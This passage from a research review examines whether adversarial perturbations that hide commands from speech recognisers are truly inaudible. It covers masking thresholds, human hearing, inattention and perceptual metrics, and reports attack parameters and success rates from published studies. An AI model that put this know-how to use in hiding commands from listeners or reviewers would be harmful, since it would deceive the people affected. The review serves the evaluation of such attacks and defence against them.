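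The penalty discourages an excess but does not forbid one, because it is weighed against how well the attack works. Qin and colleagues do not report how much excess remained in the finished clips. To keep the computation stable, they also compared powers rather than decibels, so the penalty for exceeding a threshold by 3 dB is 100,000 times larger when the threshold is 60 dB than when it is 10 dB. The penalty is therefore weakest in faint stretches such as pauses, where perturbations are easiest to hear.

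Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used hearing thresholds from MP3 coding to define a limit on changes to a recording, with an optional tolerance. At each time t and frequency k, D(t,k) is the size of the change in decibels, relative to the loudest point in the recording, and H(t,k) is the threshold. The strict rule is D ≤ H, and the relaxed rule is D ≤ H + λ, where they tried values of λ from 0 to 50 dB. They thought some tolerance was reasonable because the thresholds are tight, and they called 20 dB a good trade-off, though it allows changes with a hundred times the power of the threshold.

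They then measured how far the perturbations in the finished clips exceeded the threshold. The mean excess in the table covers all times and frequencies, with zero wherever the perturbation stayed below the threshold. The last column shows the word error rate, which compares the machine's transcript with the attacker's intended text.

| Tolerance λ | Mean excess, speech | Word error rate, speech |
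|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 10.11 dB | 2% |
| 50 dB | 6.67 dB | 7% |
| 30 dB | 5.88 dB | 16% |
| 20 dB | 5.49 dB | 36% |
| 10 dB | 4.70 dB | 93% |
| 0 dB | 3.05 dB | 138% |

The thresholds reduced the mean excess by more than two-thirds. But even with no tolerance (λ = 0) it was 3.05 dB, partly because a change at one frequency spills over into its neighbours. This average includes points with no excess, so the other points must have exceeded the threshold by more, for example by an average of about 12 dB if they made up a quarter of the total. Music masked the changes better, with a mean excess of 2.02 dB at λ = 0 and 4.92 dB without thresholds.

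At λ = 0, the attack mostly failed. The error rate was 138%, which is possible because extra words count as errors, and it means that the speech recogniser, Kaldi, usually transcribed something quite different from the attacker's text. A year later, Qin and colleagues got every transcript they wanted from Lingvo with their penalty in place, so the conflict between success and masking seen in 2018 does not hold in general.

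Both studies also tested their clips on listeners. These tests were necessary because staying under or near a calculated threshold is evidence of inaudibility only to the extent that the calculation matches human hearing.

### The record in audio coding

The best evidence for masking models comes from audio coding. *Psychoacoustic Calibration of Loss Functions for Efficient End-to-End Neural Audio Coding* (2021) compared two coders of the same size and bitrate. They differed only in that one had been trained to push its noise below the masking threshold. Ten audio experts rated that one better. At a higher bitrate, it came close to the quality of MP3.

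Coders still rely on such models, but an average distance from the threshold can be misleading. Abate, Soule and Bosi (2026), in *Lightweight Neural Prediction for MDCT-Based Perceptual Audio Coding*, measured a basic coder's noise at an average of 15.6 dB below the threshold on 70 recordings. Seventeen trained listeners then compared several coders with the originals on a scale of 0 to 100. They rated the best coder 28 points above the basic one, so they must have heard something wrong with the basic one. The versions they heard used slightly more data than those behind the 15.6 dB figure, and so presumably had less noise. The most likely explanation is that the noise rose above the threshold at some moments and frequencies, though the threshold itself may also have been too high.

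These listeners were trained and could play the original for comparison. Someone who hears only the coded version would probably miss more. A coder's designers can accept this uncertainty because they aim to satisfy typical listeners at a given file size.

Adversarial attacks test a masking model more severely than audio coding does, because coding noise doesn't tend to concentrate where the model is wrong. A perturbation that reaches the predicted masking threshold everywhere will be audible wherever that threshold is too high, even if the model is right on average.

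### How large the errors are

Necciari and colleagues point out that most masking models in audio software are based on experiments with long sounds or sounds that cover many frequencies, but the software applies them to short sounds that cover few frequencies. Some programs combine masking across frequency with masking across time by adding the two, which clearly contradicts measurements.

They also compared their measurements with the predictions of two models of the inner ear. Across all conditions, the typical (root mean square) error was 5.7 dB for one model and 7.7 dB for the other, rising to 8.4 and 11.8 dB when both bursts started together. An error of 6 dB means the measured threshold has four times the predicted power, or a quarter of it. These research models were more detailed than an MPEG-style calculation, but very short bursts are a hard test, and only four people took part.

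One of the conditions directly tests the formula that Qin and colleagues use. When the added sound has the same frequency and timing as the masker, listeners hear only a change in loudness, not a second sound. The four listeners needed an increase of 1.3 to 2.5 dB to notice, with an average of 1.8 dB. For a 4 kHz tone, the formula requires the added tone to be at least 10.8 dB weaker than the masker, and a tone at that limit can raise the level by 2.2 dB. So the formula is close here, but slightly too generous. Longer tones would be a stricter test, because people notice smaller changes in them.

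People can still sometimes hear a sound below their threshold, even when the threshold is measured perfectly. Necciari and colleagues played three intervals, asked which one contained the added sound, and set the threshold at the level where people were right 79% of the time. Egger and colleagues used the same method with a target of 71%. Somewhat below the threshold, people are right less often, but still more often than the 33% expected from guessing. In another of Egger and colleagues' experiments, eight listeners rated how clearly a tone stood out from noise. When the tone was 10 dB below their own threshold, six of them gave ratings close to zero, but the other two gave higher ratings. Ratings like these can reflect expectation as well as hearing, so they are weaker evidence than a forced choice.

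### Playback level

Calculating a masking threshold from a sound file requires an assumption about how loudly someone will play it. Qin and colleagues set the loudest component at 96 dB and Schönherr and colleagues set it at 95 dB, both far louder than ordinary conversation. These levels are cautious for the threshold in quiet, because a listener who plays the clip more softly will hear fewer of the faint sounds in the pauses.

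For the upward spread of masking, however, it is incautious, because a softer tone spreads its masking upwards much less. Suppose that the loudest component of a clip is a 1 kHz tone at 96 dB. The formula then allows an added sound at 2 kHz of up to 59 dB. If someone plays the clip 30 dB more softly, the tone is at 66 dB and an added sound at that limit is at 29 dB. The same formula now puts the threshold at 2 kHz at about 0 dB, so the added sound is 29 dB above it. At 1.2 kHz, an added sound at the limit would be 13 dB above the threshold.

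Turning the volume down can make a perturbation audible. The effect should be smaller in a real clip, because speech often has other components near 2 kHz that would help mask the perturbation. But a clip that satisfies the definition at one volume may not satisfy it at another.

### Two ears

The calculations described so far treat the listener as having one ear. People compare the sounds at their two ears, which can make a masked sound audible again. This effect is called binaural unmasking. For pure tones in broadband noise, it lowers the detection threshold by up to about 15 dB at 250 Hz. The benefit shrinks to 2 or 3 dB by 1,500 Hz and stays there at higher frequencies.

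Egger and colleagues measured how loud a 700 Hz tone had to be for listeners to hear it through five narrow bands of noise. The noise was the same at both ears. When the tone was also the same at both ears, listeners needed 48.9 dB to hear it. When the tone's wave was shifted by 150 degrees between the ears, they needed 13.9 dB less. In *Masking release by combined spatial and masker-fluctuation effects*, Middlebrooks (2017) used loudspeakers, with the noise in front of the listener. Moving the tone from the front to the right lowered the threshold by 17 to 22 dB on average, depending on the kind of noise and its level.

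This gap in the models matters for stereo recordings if the perturbation differs between the channels, and for a perturbation that comes from a different loudspeaker than the speech. In both cases, a one-channel model would allow too much perturbation. The gap doesn't matter for a single-channel recording played over headphones, because both ears receive the same mixture of speech and perturbation. *Binaural detection thresholds and audio quality of speech and music signals* uses a separate two-ear model to predict how people judge spatial distortion.

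### Maskers that fluctuate

Many natural sounds get louder and softer at many frequencies at once. Listeners can use this shared pattern to detect a sound that doesn't follow it, and the resulting drop in threshold is called comodulation masking release. Egger and colleagues tested it with five bands of noise that fluctuated either independently or together. The average power at each frequency was the same in both cases, so the power spectrum model predicts the same threshold, but listeners' thresholds were 10.7 dB lower when the bands fluctuated together.

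More masking noise can make a sound easier to hear. *Mechanisms of auditory masking in marine mammals* describes how Branstetter and Finneran played dolphins a 10 kHz tone in noise whose level rose and fell in step across frequencies. As they widened the band of noise, the tone first became harder to detect, as in Fletcher's experiment. Once the band was wider than one auditory filter, adding more noise made the tone easier to detect.

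The two kinds of release can combine. With both, Egger and colleagues' listeners heard the tone at 26.7 dB, which was 22 dB lower than at first and less than a hundredth of the power. With loudspeakers, Middlebrooks found combined drops of 24 and 25 dB at two levels of noise. But the combined drop did not always equal the sum of the separate ones. At the lower noise level, it was 5.6 dB smaller. In a second experiment, a brief tone in a momentary dip in the noise was hardly easier to hear than one at a peak when both came from the front. When the tone came from the side, the dip lowered the threshold by a further 5 to 10 dB.

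Speech also fluctuates together across frequencies, because a speaker's voice gets louder and quieter as a whole. The models capture part of this by recalculating the threshold for every window, but they average over fluctuations faster than the window. A steady hiss under speech is probably easier to hear than the models predict. A perturbation that closely follows the threshold would get louder and quieter with the speech, which should give listeners less of a cue. The experiments used steady tones, so they don't show how much of the 10.7 dB would remain for such a perturbation.

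### Different listeners

A model gives one threshold for everyone, but listeners differ. In the experiment by Egger and colleagues, the benefit of having two ears ranged from 8.7 dB in one listener to 20.4 dB in another, with the same tone and noise. All eight listeners were between 22 and 28 years old and had normal hearing, though "normal" covers a wide range. This study, like those by Necciari and colleagues and Middlebrooks, accepted people whose thresholds in quiet were up to 15 dB above the standard.

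People with inner ear damage often have broader auditory filters, so sounds mask each other more than the models predict. A calculated threshold may be too strict for them and too lenient for people with the keenest hearing, and an attacker seldom chooses who will be listening.

### Filters and amplification

The models assume that people hear the clip as it was made, but a reviewer with ordinary audio software can change it first. Suppose an attacker adds a 42 dB tone at 1.2 kHz to a clip that contains a 70 dB tone at 1 kHz. The louder tone raises the hearing threshold at 1.2 kHz to 43 dB, just above the level of the added tone. If the reviewer filters out everything below 1.1 kHz, the louder tone is removed and the threshold falls to 3 dB, which leaves the added tone 39 dB above it.

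Filtering real speech is less effective. Much of a perturbation may lie at the same frequencies as the speech that masks it, where no filter can separate them. The reviewer also has to guess where to look and know what clean speech sounds like through the same filter. A reviewer who has the clean clip can simply subtract it, which leaves only the perturbation.

Turning up the volume helps a listener hear the perturbation mainly in the pauses, where the only limit may be the threshold in quiet. Amplifying a pause that was completely silent in the clean clip would reveal whatever the attacker added. But if the pause contained room noise, amplification would make that louder too, and the noise could still mask the perturbation.

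### Adding a safety margin

One could answer these objections by setting the limit below the calculated threshold, which amounts to a negative λ. A margin of 10 dB would cover the typical overall error of the two models that Necciari and colleagues tested, and most of the comodulation release that Egger and colleagues measured. About 25 dB would cover the average combined effect of comodulation and listening with two ears, and some of the differences between listeners. Such a margin would make the definition of inaudible considerably safer for someone who just plays the clip at the assumed level. It would also make attacks harder, since Schönherr and colleagues' attack mostly failed even without a margin.

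A margin does not help against a reviewer who removes the masker. In the example with the filter, the margin would have to be about 40 dB, which is all of the masking at 1.2 kHz. The limit would then be the threshold in quiet, and a reviewer could still amplify what was left.

A margin also doesn't help if the finished clip exceeds the limit, as the clips at λ = 0 did by an average of 3.05 dB. Researchers who rely on a masking threshold should measure the finished clip and report the largest excess and where it occurs, since the mean can hide both. They should also state the playback level they assumed, because the same clip can pass at one volume and fail at another.

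## Can a change be heard and still pass as ordinary?

A masking model predicts whether people can hear an added sound, but not what they will think it is. Someone who hears a crackle under a voice may dismiss it as a microphone fault. People also miss sounds that any masking model would class as audible. Both outcomes depend on how listeners divide what reaches their ears into separate sounds, and on which of those sounds they pay attention to.

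### How people sort a mixture of sounds

When two people talk beside a running tap, each ear receives a single pressure wave, yet a listener hears two voices and a tap. The psychologist Albert Bregman called the process that separates these sounds auditory scene analysis and described it in a 1990 book of that name. In his account, hearing breaks the mixture into components and uses four kinds of evidence to link those that probably came from the same source.

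- Common onset: components that start and stop together probably belong together. One that starts a few hundredths of a second before the rest tends to stand out.
- Harmonicity: a voice on a steady note produces frequencies that are multiples of one number, such as 200, 400 and 600 Hz, and people hear a single sound. If the 600 Hz component moves to 630 Hz, they tend to hear it as a separate tone.
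- Continuity: a sound that changes smoothly is probably still the same sound, while a sudden jump suggests a new one.
- Location: components from the same direction probably share a source.

Location helps people separate sounds but is not essential. Bregman pointed out to other researchers in an online discussion that people can separate sounds on a radio with one loudspeaker, or with only one working ear. The other cues are therefore available even in a single-channel recording.

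A demonstration with two tones shows how strong grouping can be. A high tone and a low tone repeat in the pattern high, low, high, pause. When the tones are slow and close in pitch, people hear one melody with a galloping rhythm. When they are an octave apart and play at about ten a second, the gallop disappears and people hear two series of evenly spaced tones, a high one and a slower low one. They find it hard to judge the timing of one series against the other. At speeds and spacings in between, the same recording can sound either way.

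In *Auditory scene analysis*, Bregman (1993) calls this basic grouping "primitive", meaning that it happens before attention. It also needs no learning, though people add learned knowledge to it, for example when they pick out their own name or a familiar tune in a noisy room. Primitive grouping should therefore be fairly similar across listeners, while learned grouping varies. An audio engineer may recognise a compression fault where someone else hears only a slightly odd voice.

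Bregman's book also says that when a sound suddenly becomes more complex, people tend to hear the old sound continuing and a new one joining it. A hiss that starts in the middle of a sentence is therefore likely to seem like an event, while the same hiss running through the whole clip is more likely to seem like a feature of the recording.

### Missing a sound that the ear registers

Researchers have to minimize energetic masking to measure informational masking. *Informational masking* (Durlach, Mason and colleagues, 2003) did so by leaving a frequency gap around the sound listeners were trying to hear.

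In the basic version, the target is a 1 kHz tone played with eight other tones. Their frequencies change at random every time and can fall anywhere from 200 to 5,000 Hz except between 800 and 1,250 Hz. This gap keeps them out of the auditory filter that responds most to the target. On each trial, listeners hear two bursts of sound and say which one contained the target. A computer then raises or lowers the target's level until it finds their threshold.

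Durlach and colleagues ran five experiments of this kind with the same five listeners. When the target resembled the other tones, those tones raised its threshold by an average of 44.5 dB. Energetic masking can explain only part of that increase. Each of the eight random tones had a level of 60 dB. According to the formula in the previous section, a single tone at that level at the edge of the gap would raise the threshold at 1 kHz by about 22 dB, and most of the random tones were further from 1 kHz than that.

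The researchers then changed only the target, so that it differed from the other tones. In one experiment, the target started a tenth of a second late. This made it a third shorter, so it had less energy at any given level, but listeners could hear it when it was 18 dB quieter on average. In other experiments, the target glided down in pitch while the others glided up, or played in only one ear while the others played in both. Across all five experiments, such differences reduced average masking from 44.5 to 27.8 dB.

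Listeners varied widely. When the target resembled the other tones, the average masking was 33 dB for one listener and 54 dB for another. The benefit of the late start ranged from 1 to 41 dB.

Brain recordings confirm that the missed tones reach the auditory cortex. Gutschalk, Micheyl and Oxenham (2008), in *Neural Correlates of Auditory Perceptual Awareness under Informational Masking*, played twelve listeners ten-second sequences in which one tone repeated steadily among random ones, again separated from them by a gap in frequency. By the end of a sequence, listeners had reported the repeating tone about 60% of the time, with few false alarms. Early responses in the auditory cortex were equally strong whether or not they reported it. A later response, between about 50 and 250 milliseconds after each tone, appeared only when they reported it.

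Informational masking also affects speech. Kidd, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *Determining the energetic and informational components of speech-on-speech masking*, asked people to follow one voice while two or four others spoke. Listeners did better when the other talkers were of the opposite sex to the target, when their speech was played backwards, or when it came from a different direction. The researchers then removed the parts of the mixture, at each moment and frequency, where the other voices were stronger than the target. Listeners now did equally well in all the conditions, so energetic masking was about the same throughout, and the earlier advantages must have come mainly from reduced confusion.

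Some perturbations well above the masking threshold may therefore go unheard. But informational masking is a poor basis for limiting perturbations, because it varies widely between listeners and can shrink by tens of decibels when the added sound starts a tenth of a second late.

### Missing an extra voice or a change of voice

People also miss sounds that are loud enough to hear and easy to separate from other sounds, if they are attending to something else. In *Gorillas we have missed* (2012), Dalton and Fraenkel recorded a lifelike scene using a dummy head with microphones in its ears. Two women talk while wrapping a present, and two men talk while preparing food. Halfway through, another man walks across the room repeating "I'm a gorilla" for 19 seconds.

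Half of the 40 listeners had to follow the women's conversation and the other half the men's. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they had heard anything unusual. Of the 20 people who followed the women, 14 (70%) did not mention the gorilla, compared with two of the 20 who followed the men. Two of the 14 did recall an extra voice when asked whether anyone else had been in the room. In a second experiment, the gorilla walked through the middle of the women's conversation, and 55% of the people following it still missed him.

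Everyone then heard the scene again, listening for anything unusual. Seven people across the two experiments still missed the gorilla, and the researchers left them out of the results. He was clearly audible to the rest. Dalton and Fraenkel suggest that listeners who followed the women may have merged him with the men's conversation into a single background stream, though studies disagree on whether people separate streams they aren't attending to. Nobody had to guess whether there had been a gorilla, so some who missed him may have had a weak impression that they didn't report.

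*Change Deafness* (Vitevitch, 2003) describes an experiment in which some listeners missed a change in the voice they were attending to. They heard 100 separate words and repeated each one aloud as quickly as they could. Halfway through, after a one-minute break, a different man spoke the words. Five of 12 listeners (42%) failed to notice the change, as did eight of 14 (57%) who had no break. Twelve others heard the same man throughout, and none reported a change.

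The two voices were easy to tell apart. Another group heard pairs of words and had to say whether the voices matched, and they answered correctly for about 92% of the pairs with different voices. The listeners who repeated words were presumably attending to the words and not the speaker. These groups were small, but other studies have found similar results. *Slow change deafness* (Neuhoff, Wayand and colleagues, 2015) reports that nearly half of listeners missed a gradual change of three semitones (about 19% in frequency) in the pitch of continuous speech. In an interview study described in The Psychologist, no participant remarked on the change when a different interviewer took over partway through.

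People who listen for a change are more likely to notice it, but some still miss it. *The unnoticed zoo* (Utz, Knauss and Carbon, 2022) describes an experiment in which the announcer changed halfway through a sports broadcast. Among people listening for the content, 85% missed the change, compared with 32% of those listening for a new announcer.

Utz and colleagues added animal sounds to well-known music. Their 36 participants heard 20 pieces, ten of them altered, and had to count something in each, such as drumbeats or a repeated word. They missed 31% of the animal sounds, but recognised them as odd when they heard the pieces again without counting. Nobody reported an animal in an unaltered piece. More than a third of the misses came after the listener had already noticed a different animal, so listeners could miss a sound even when they knew that such sounds might occur.

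The miss rate ranged from 4% for a lion in *The Moldau* to 69% for a wolf in "Ain't No Sunshine". Loudness, roughness and suddenness did not predict which animals people would miss. But with ten altered pieces, the analysis could have detected only a strong relationship.

Some listeners said on the second hearing that they might have heard the animal the first time but had taken it for part of the music. Utz and colleagues counted these cases as detections. They also excluded any piece the listener didn't know, because the listener might have assumed the animal belonged there. These rules suit a study of attention, but a study of altered inputs would need different ones. A person who takes a howl for part of the arrangement has noticed the sound but not the alteration, and a reviewer usually hears unfamiliar recordings, which Utz and colleagues excluded.

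### Hearing speech that is not there

People can hear speech sounds that are missing from a recording. In *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds* (1970), Richard Warren replaced the first "s" of "legislatures" in a recorded sentence with a cough. Of 20 listeners, 19 said that no speech sound was missing, and the other named the wrong sound. The listeners heard the cough, but none could say exactly where in the sentence it came. When silence replaced the sound instead, listeners could tell that something was missing.

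This effect is called phonemic restoration. Automatic grouping and learned knowledge both seem to contribute. The cough could have drowned out an "s", so people hear the cough as a separate event over continuous speech, and their knowledge of English supplies the missing sound.

Replacing the "s" with a cough changes the recording more than replacing it with silence, but it hides the loss better. Numerical measures of the change therefore rank the two in the wrong order for how noticeable the loss is. People also hear the cough clearly and still treat it as ordinary. A reviewer's report that a sentence sounded complete is therefore weak evidence that all of it was there.

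### A survey about altered music

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, asked listeners questions that separate noticing a sound from understanding it. They had altered four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and an Owl City pop song so that DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser of the time, transcribed them as short commands when they played through a loudspeaker or over the radio. The perturbations stayed between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, but no masking threshold or fixed cap limited their size. In one clip, the perturbation had almost as much power as the music.

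For each of six clips, 25 people took an online survey. They heard the clip three times and answered a different question each time.

1. Did you hear anything abnormal?
2. The clip contains a voice. Did you hear any words?
3. Which of these eight phrases was in it?

| Music and phrase | Signal-to-noise ratio | Heard something abnormal | Heard the phrase | Picked it from eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
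| Bach, "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 36% | 0% | 4% |
| Bach, "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 56% | 0% | 4% |
| Bach, "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| Owl City, "hello world" | 11.8 dB | 32% | 0% | 4% |
| Owl City, "open the door" | 13.4 dB | 44% | 0% | 8% |
| Owl City, "ok google" | 2.6 dB | 48% | 0% | 0% |

On average, 44% of listeners heard something abnormal, but none made out the phrase, even after learning that there was a voice. The last question listed eight possible phrases, and 104 of the 150 answers were "not sure". The other 46 named a phrase, and six of those (13%) were right, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing.

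Yakura and Sakuma conclude that their clips "sound like mere noise and are almost unnoticeable to humans". Listeners' comments support the first half of that conclusion well. People who heard something abnormal compared it to birds in the background, a bad Skype connection or heavy compression, and none mentioned a message. These comments also fit scene analysis. Listeners who wrote about birds had separated the perturbation from the music, while those who wrote about compression had apparently merged the two into a single sound of poor quality.

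Nearly half of the listeners noticed something, so the clips are "almost unnoticeable" only if noticing means recognising a hidden command. The survey provides good evidence that listeners do not understand the clips and some evidence that they explain them away, but it counts against the claim that the clips sound natural.

It is unclear how strongly this evidence counts against that claim, because Yakura and Sakuma report no answers for the clean music. Qin and colleagues' listeners heard noise in clean audiobooks 19% of the time. If listeners had called the clean music abnormal at that rate, d′ would be about 0.7. If 40% had done so, it would be about 0.1. Listeners who hear four seconds of music from an unknown source and are then asked whether it is abnormal could well raise many false alarms.

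Yakura and Sakuma also argue that their listeners were more alert than an attacker's victims would be. This argument is reasonable for people who hear the music in a shop, but not for a reviewer, whose job is to look for problems.

The first section suggested that a reviewer who reads the machine's transcript might then hear the hidden command. The answers to the last question suggest that this may not work for every attack. Abdullah and colleagues' commands were distorted speech, so a listener who knew the words could try to match them to the sounds. Yakura and Sakuma's perturbations seem to contain little that people can recognise as speech, even with the right phrase in front of them. The transcript would still be useful, because a reviewer could see that the machine had transcribed cello music as "open the door".

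Chen and Ghadiyaram's 2026 tests, described earlier, showed a similar gap between noticing and understanding.

### Why there is no single decibel limit

Staying below the masking threshold is still enough for a sound to go unnoticed, because listeners can't hear it. Above the threshold, a loud enough noise will attract attention, but sounds at the same level can have very different effects, depending on how they relate to the rest of the recording and what the listener expects.

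Level alone is a weak guide to whether people will hear a change or find it abnormal. A 40 dB hiss may pass as room noise in a phone call but seem like a fault in a studio recording. Durlach and colleagues changed the level at which people heard a tone by an average of 18 dB just by delaying its start. In Yakura and Sakuma's survey, the ratio of perturbation power to music power was about 20 times higher for the strongest perturbation than for the weakest. The shares of listeners who heard something abnormal were 48% and 44%, a difference of one person in groups of 25, though groups that small can't rule out a moderate effect of level.

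Researchers could still measure a limit for one kind of recording, one kind of added sound and one listening task by finding the level at which half of the listeners report something that doesn't belong. The result would apply only to that combination. Changing the task alone can make a large difference, as Dalton and Fraenkel found when they asked people to follow the men instead of the women.

### Which cues could be modelled and tested

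A program can calculate several grouping cues from the clean clip and the perturbation. It could measure whether the two start and stop together, whether they get louder and quieter together, and whether the perturbation's frequencies fit the harmonics of the voice. For a stereo recording, it could also compare their apparent directions.

Researchers could measure how much each cue matters by holding the perturbation's level constant, varying one cue at a time, and asking listeners how many sounds they hear and what each one is. The test should include clean clips, because people sometimes report extra sounds in those too.

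Expectations are harder to model. Dickerson and Gaston (2014), in *Did you hear that?*, propose that the similarity of the sounds and the listener's uncertainty about what to listen for could predict which changes people miss. To measure similarity, listeners would rate pairs of everyday sounds, and a statistical method would turn the ratings into a map on which similar sounds lie close together. The distance between an added sound and its background could then predict how often people miss it. The map would cover only the sounds that people have rated, and a perturbation may resemble none of them.

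A general model is probably a long way off. In 2003, Durlach and colleagues wrote that no model accounted for all the results even for a tone among random tones, a far simpler case than speech.

At least one published threat model uses informational masking, but it concerns eavesdropping. *Phoneme-Based Proactive Anti-Eavesdropping with Controlled Recording Privilege* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to stop both people and machines from understanding secret recordings. The eavesdropper can clean up a recording, run it through speech recognisers and listen to it. Huang and colleagues jam the recording with fragments of speech, including vowels from the speaker's own voice, because similar sounds are harder to separate. They match pitch and speaking rate, two of the cues that help listeners tell voices apart. However, it doesn't matter if the eavesdropper notices the jamming,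 as long as the words stay unintelligible.

None of the attacks on speech systems described so far limits its perturbation by how listeners would group it, although a study not covered here may have done so. The attacks in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* and *GhostPrefix*, both from 2026, come closest because they rely on people taking the added sound for everyday noise.

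## Can a learned metric stand in for human judgement?

A learned perceptual metric takes two inputs and returns one number, which should be small when people would find the inputs alike. Researchers fit a neural network to human judgements of many pairs of inputs, so they don't have to work out how masking, grouping or expectation operate. If the metric were accurate for adversarial inputs, they could use it to limit perturbations and would need far fewer listeners.

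### How LPIPS compares two pictures

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang et al., 2018) introduced the best-known learned metric, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). Zhang and colleagues showed people a small square from a photograph and two distorted copies of it, and asked which copy was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, small shifts, JPEG compression and the flaws that image-editing networks leave behind. People made 484,000 of these choices, at about three seconds each.

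The metric starts from a network already trained on another task, usually naming the objects in photographs. Each layer of the network turns a picture into a grid of positions. At each position it produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each visual feature that the layer responds to. To compare a picture x with a distorted copy x₀, a program runs both through the network and calculates:

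d(x, x₀) = Σₗ 1/(HₗWₗ) Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗᵢⱼ − ŷ₀ₗᵢⱼ)‖²

Here l is the layer, Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of its grid, and i and j give the position. The symbols ŷ and ŷ₀ stand for the two pictures' activations, scaled so that the list at each position has an L2 norm of 1. The sign ⊙ multiplies each difference by its feature's weight in the list wₗ.

Suppose a layer has only two features, and the activations at one position are (3, 4) for the original and (4, 3) for the copy. Scaling turns them into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the differences are −0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying these by weights of 1 and 0.5 gives −0.2 and 0.1, whose squares sum to 0.05. The program averages these sums over all positions in each layer, then adds the layer averages.

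Human judgements determine the weights. In the simplest version, Zhang and colleagues left the network unchanged and adjusted only the weights (1,472 for a network called VGG) until the distances predicted people's choices as well as possible.

People often disagree about which copy is closer to the original, so even a person would match other people's choices only 73.9% of the time. L2 matched people's choices 63.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three networks trained to name objects scored between 67.0% and 68.9% before any fitting, so the best of them closed about half of the gap between L2 and people.

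Fitting the weights raised agreement with human judgements by at most 1.5 percentage points on pictures from real image-processing programs. Fitting the whole network improved agreement on the kinds of distortion used for fitting but reduced it on the real programs' pictures, which contained kinds of change not used for fitting.

### Two metrics for sound

In *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences*, Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether people notice a difference. Listeners heard two speech recordings of about 2.5 seconds each, which they could replay, and said whether the two were exactly the same or different. After each answer, a program estimated the distortion strength at which that listener would say "different" half the time, and played the next pair at that strength. This produced about 55,000 judgements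 close to the just noticeable difference.

Their metric, DPAM, resembles LPIPS but adds up absolute differences instead of squares:

D(x, x′) = Σₗ 1/(TₗCₗ) ‖wₗ ⊙ (Fₗ(x) − Fₗ(x′))‖₁

Fₗ stands for the activations in layer l, Tₗ for the number of time steps and Cₗ for the number of features. In the version that did best overall, the researchers trained the whole network on the judgements. A small extra network converts the distance into a predicted answer of "same" or "different".

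During training, the researchers sometimes added a quarter-second of silence to the start or end of a recording to teach the metric to ignore delays. This should prevent the error described earlier, in which an inaudible one-millisecond delay counts as a perturbation louder than the recording.

However, the judgements cover only the distortions the researchers chose: background noise, echo, compression, changes in the balance of frequencies, pops, dropouts and one artefact of speech synthesis. The check questions all had obvious differences, so they would identify inattentive listeners but not those who say "different" too readily.

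A year later, Manocha, Jin and colleagues (2021) reported in *CDPAM* that DPAM generalised poorly to distortions it was not trained on. To build a new metric, they first trained a network on about 100,000 examples, without human judgements, to separate a recording's content from its acoustic conditions. They then trained the metric on the DPAM judgements, and finally on about 30,000 new ones in which listeners chose which of two clips was closer to a third.

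The table compares both metrics with PESQ and ViSQOL, two older quality scores described below. The first four rows give the rank correlation with listeners' quality ratings. The last two show how often each metric matched listeners' judgement of which clip was closer to a reference.

| Test | PESQ | ViSQOL | DPAM | CDPAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: restored high frequencies | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
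| Ratings: synthesised words | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Ratings: echo removal | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Ratings: noise removal | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Choices: restored high frequencies | 38% | 44% | 88% | 76% |
| Choices: DPAM's own distortions | 86% | 84% | 72% | 88% |

DPAM was the best at choosing between clips with restored high frequencies, where the differences were very subtle, while PESQ did worse than chance. DPAM was much worse than the older metrics on larger differences, such as those left by noise removal.

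CDPAM did better overall but 12 percentage points worse on the subtle choices. The last stage of its training also lowered its correlation with ratings of the subtle clips, from 0.79 to 0.65. Training on large differences thus seems to have made it somewhat less accurate on small ones, which matter most for deciding whether anyone will notice a perturbation.

None of these tests included adversarial audio, so the figures show how well the metrics predict human judgements of ordinary faults in speech.

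### Why a quality score is not a detection rate

Engineers built the older scores to replace listening tests of telephone systems and noise reduction. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2001) adopted PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) as a standard and deleted it as out of date on 5 January 2024. PESQ was designed for ordinary telephone speech, and a later extension covered a wider range of frequencies. Raw PESQ scores run from −0.5 to 4.5, and a formula from ITU (2003) converts them into a mean opinion score.

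A mean opinion score is an average of ratings from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). *ViSQOL* (Hines, Skoglund and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual test, in which listeners rate the quality of speech samples and are not asked whether anything has been altered. A listener can hear a faint hiss and still call the recording good. An average of 4 could mean that everyone heard a slight fault and gave a 4, or that half heard nothing wrong and gave a 5 while the other half gave a 3. A quality score also doesn't include a false alarm rate, which is needed to calculate d′.

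The problem remains even when viewers rate visibility. In the image study by Fezza and colleagues, 5 meant "imperceptible" and 4 meant "perceptible, but not annoying". The most accurate engineered measure had a typical error of 0.28 points. If every viewer of a picture chose 4 or 5, an error of that size would misstate the share who noticed the change by 28 percentage points. The error may be smaller near the top of the scale, but researchers would have to check.

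Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, used PESQ in place of listeners. They compared two sets of altered clips, only one of which took masking into account. The masked set had a higher PESQ score (4.0 against 3.3) but a lower signal-to-noise ratio (24.1 dB against 27.9 dB), so its perturbations had about 2.4 times the power. It may well have sounded better, since masking can hide a stronger perturbation. But they also state that clips scoring close to 4.5 would sound identical to the originals, which a PESQ score cannot establish without a listening test.

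STOI (Short-Time Objective Intelligibility) predicts how many words people will understand. It measures how closely the rise and fall of energy in the altered speech follows that in the clean speech, in 15 frequency bands and over stretches of 384 milliseconds. *An Algorithm for Intelligibility Prediction of Time–Frequency Weighted Noisy Speech* (Taal, Hendriks and colleagues, 2011) tested STOI on noisy speech, some of it processed to reduce the noise. In one of the paper's three datasets, 15 Danish speakers had reported the words they could make out in five-word sentences.

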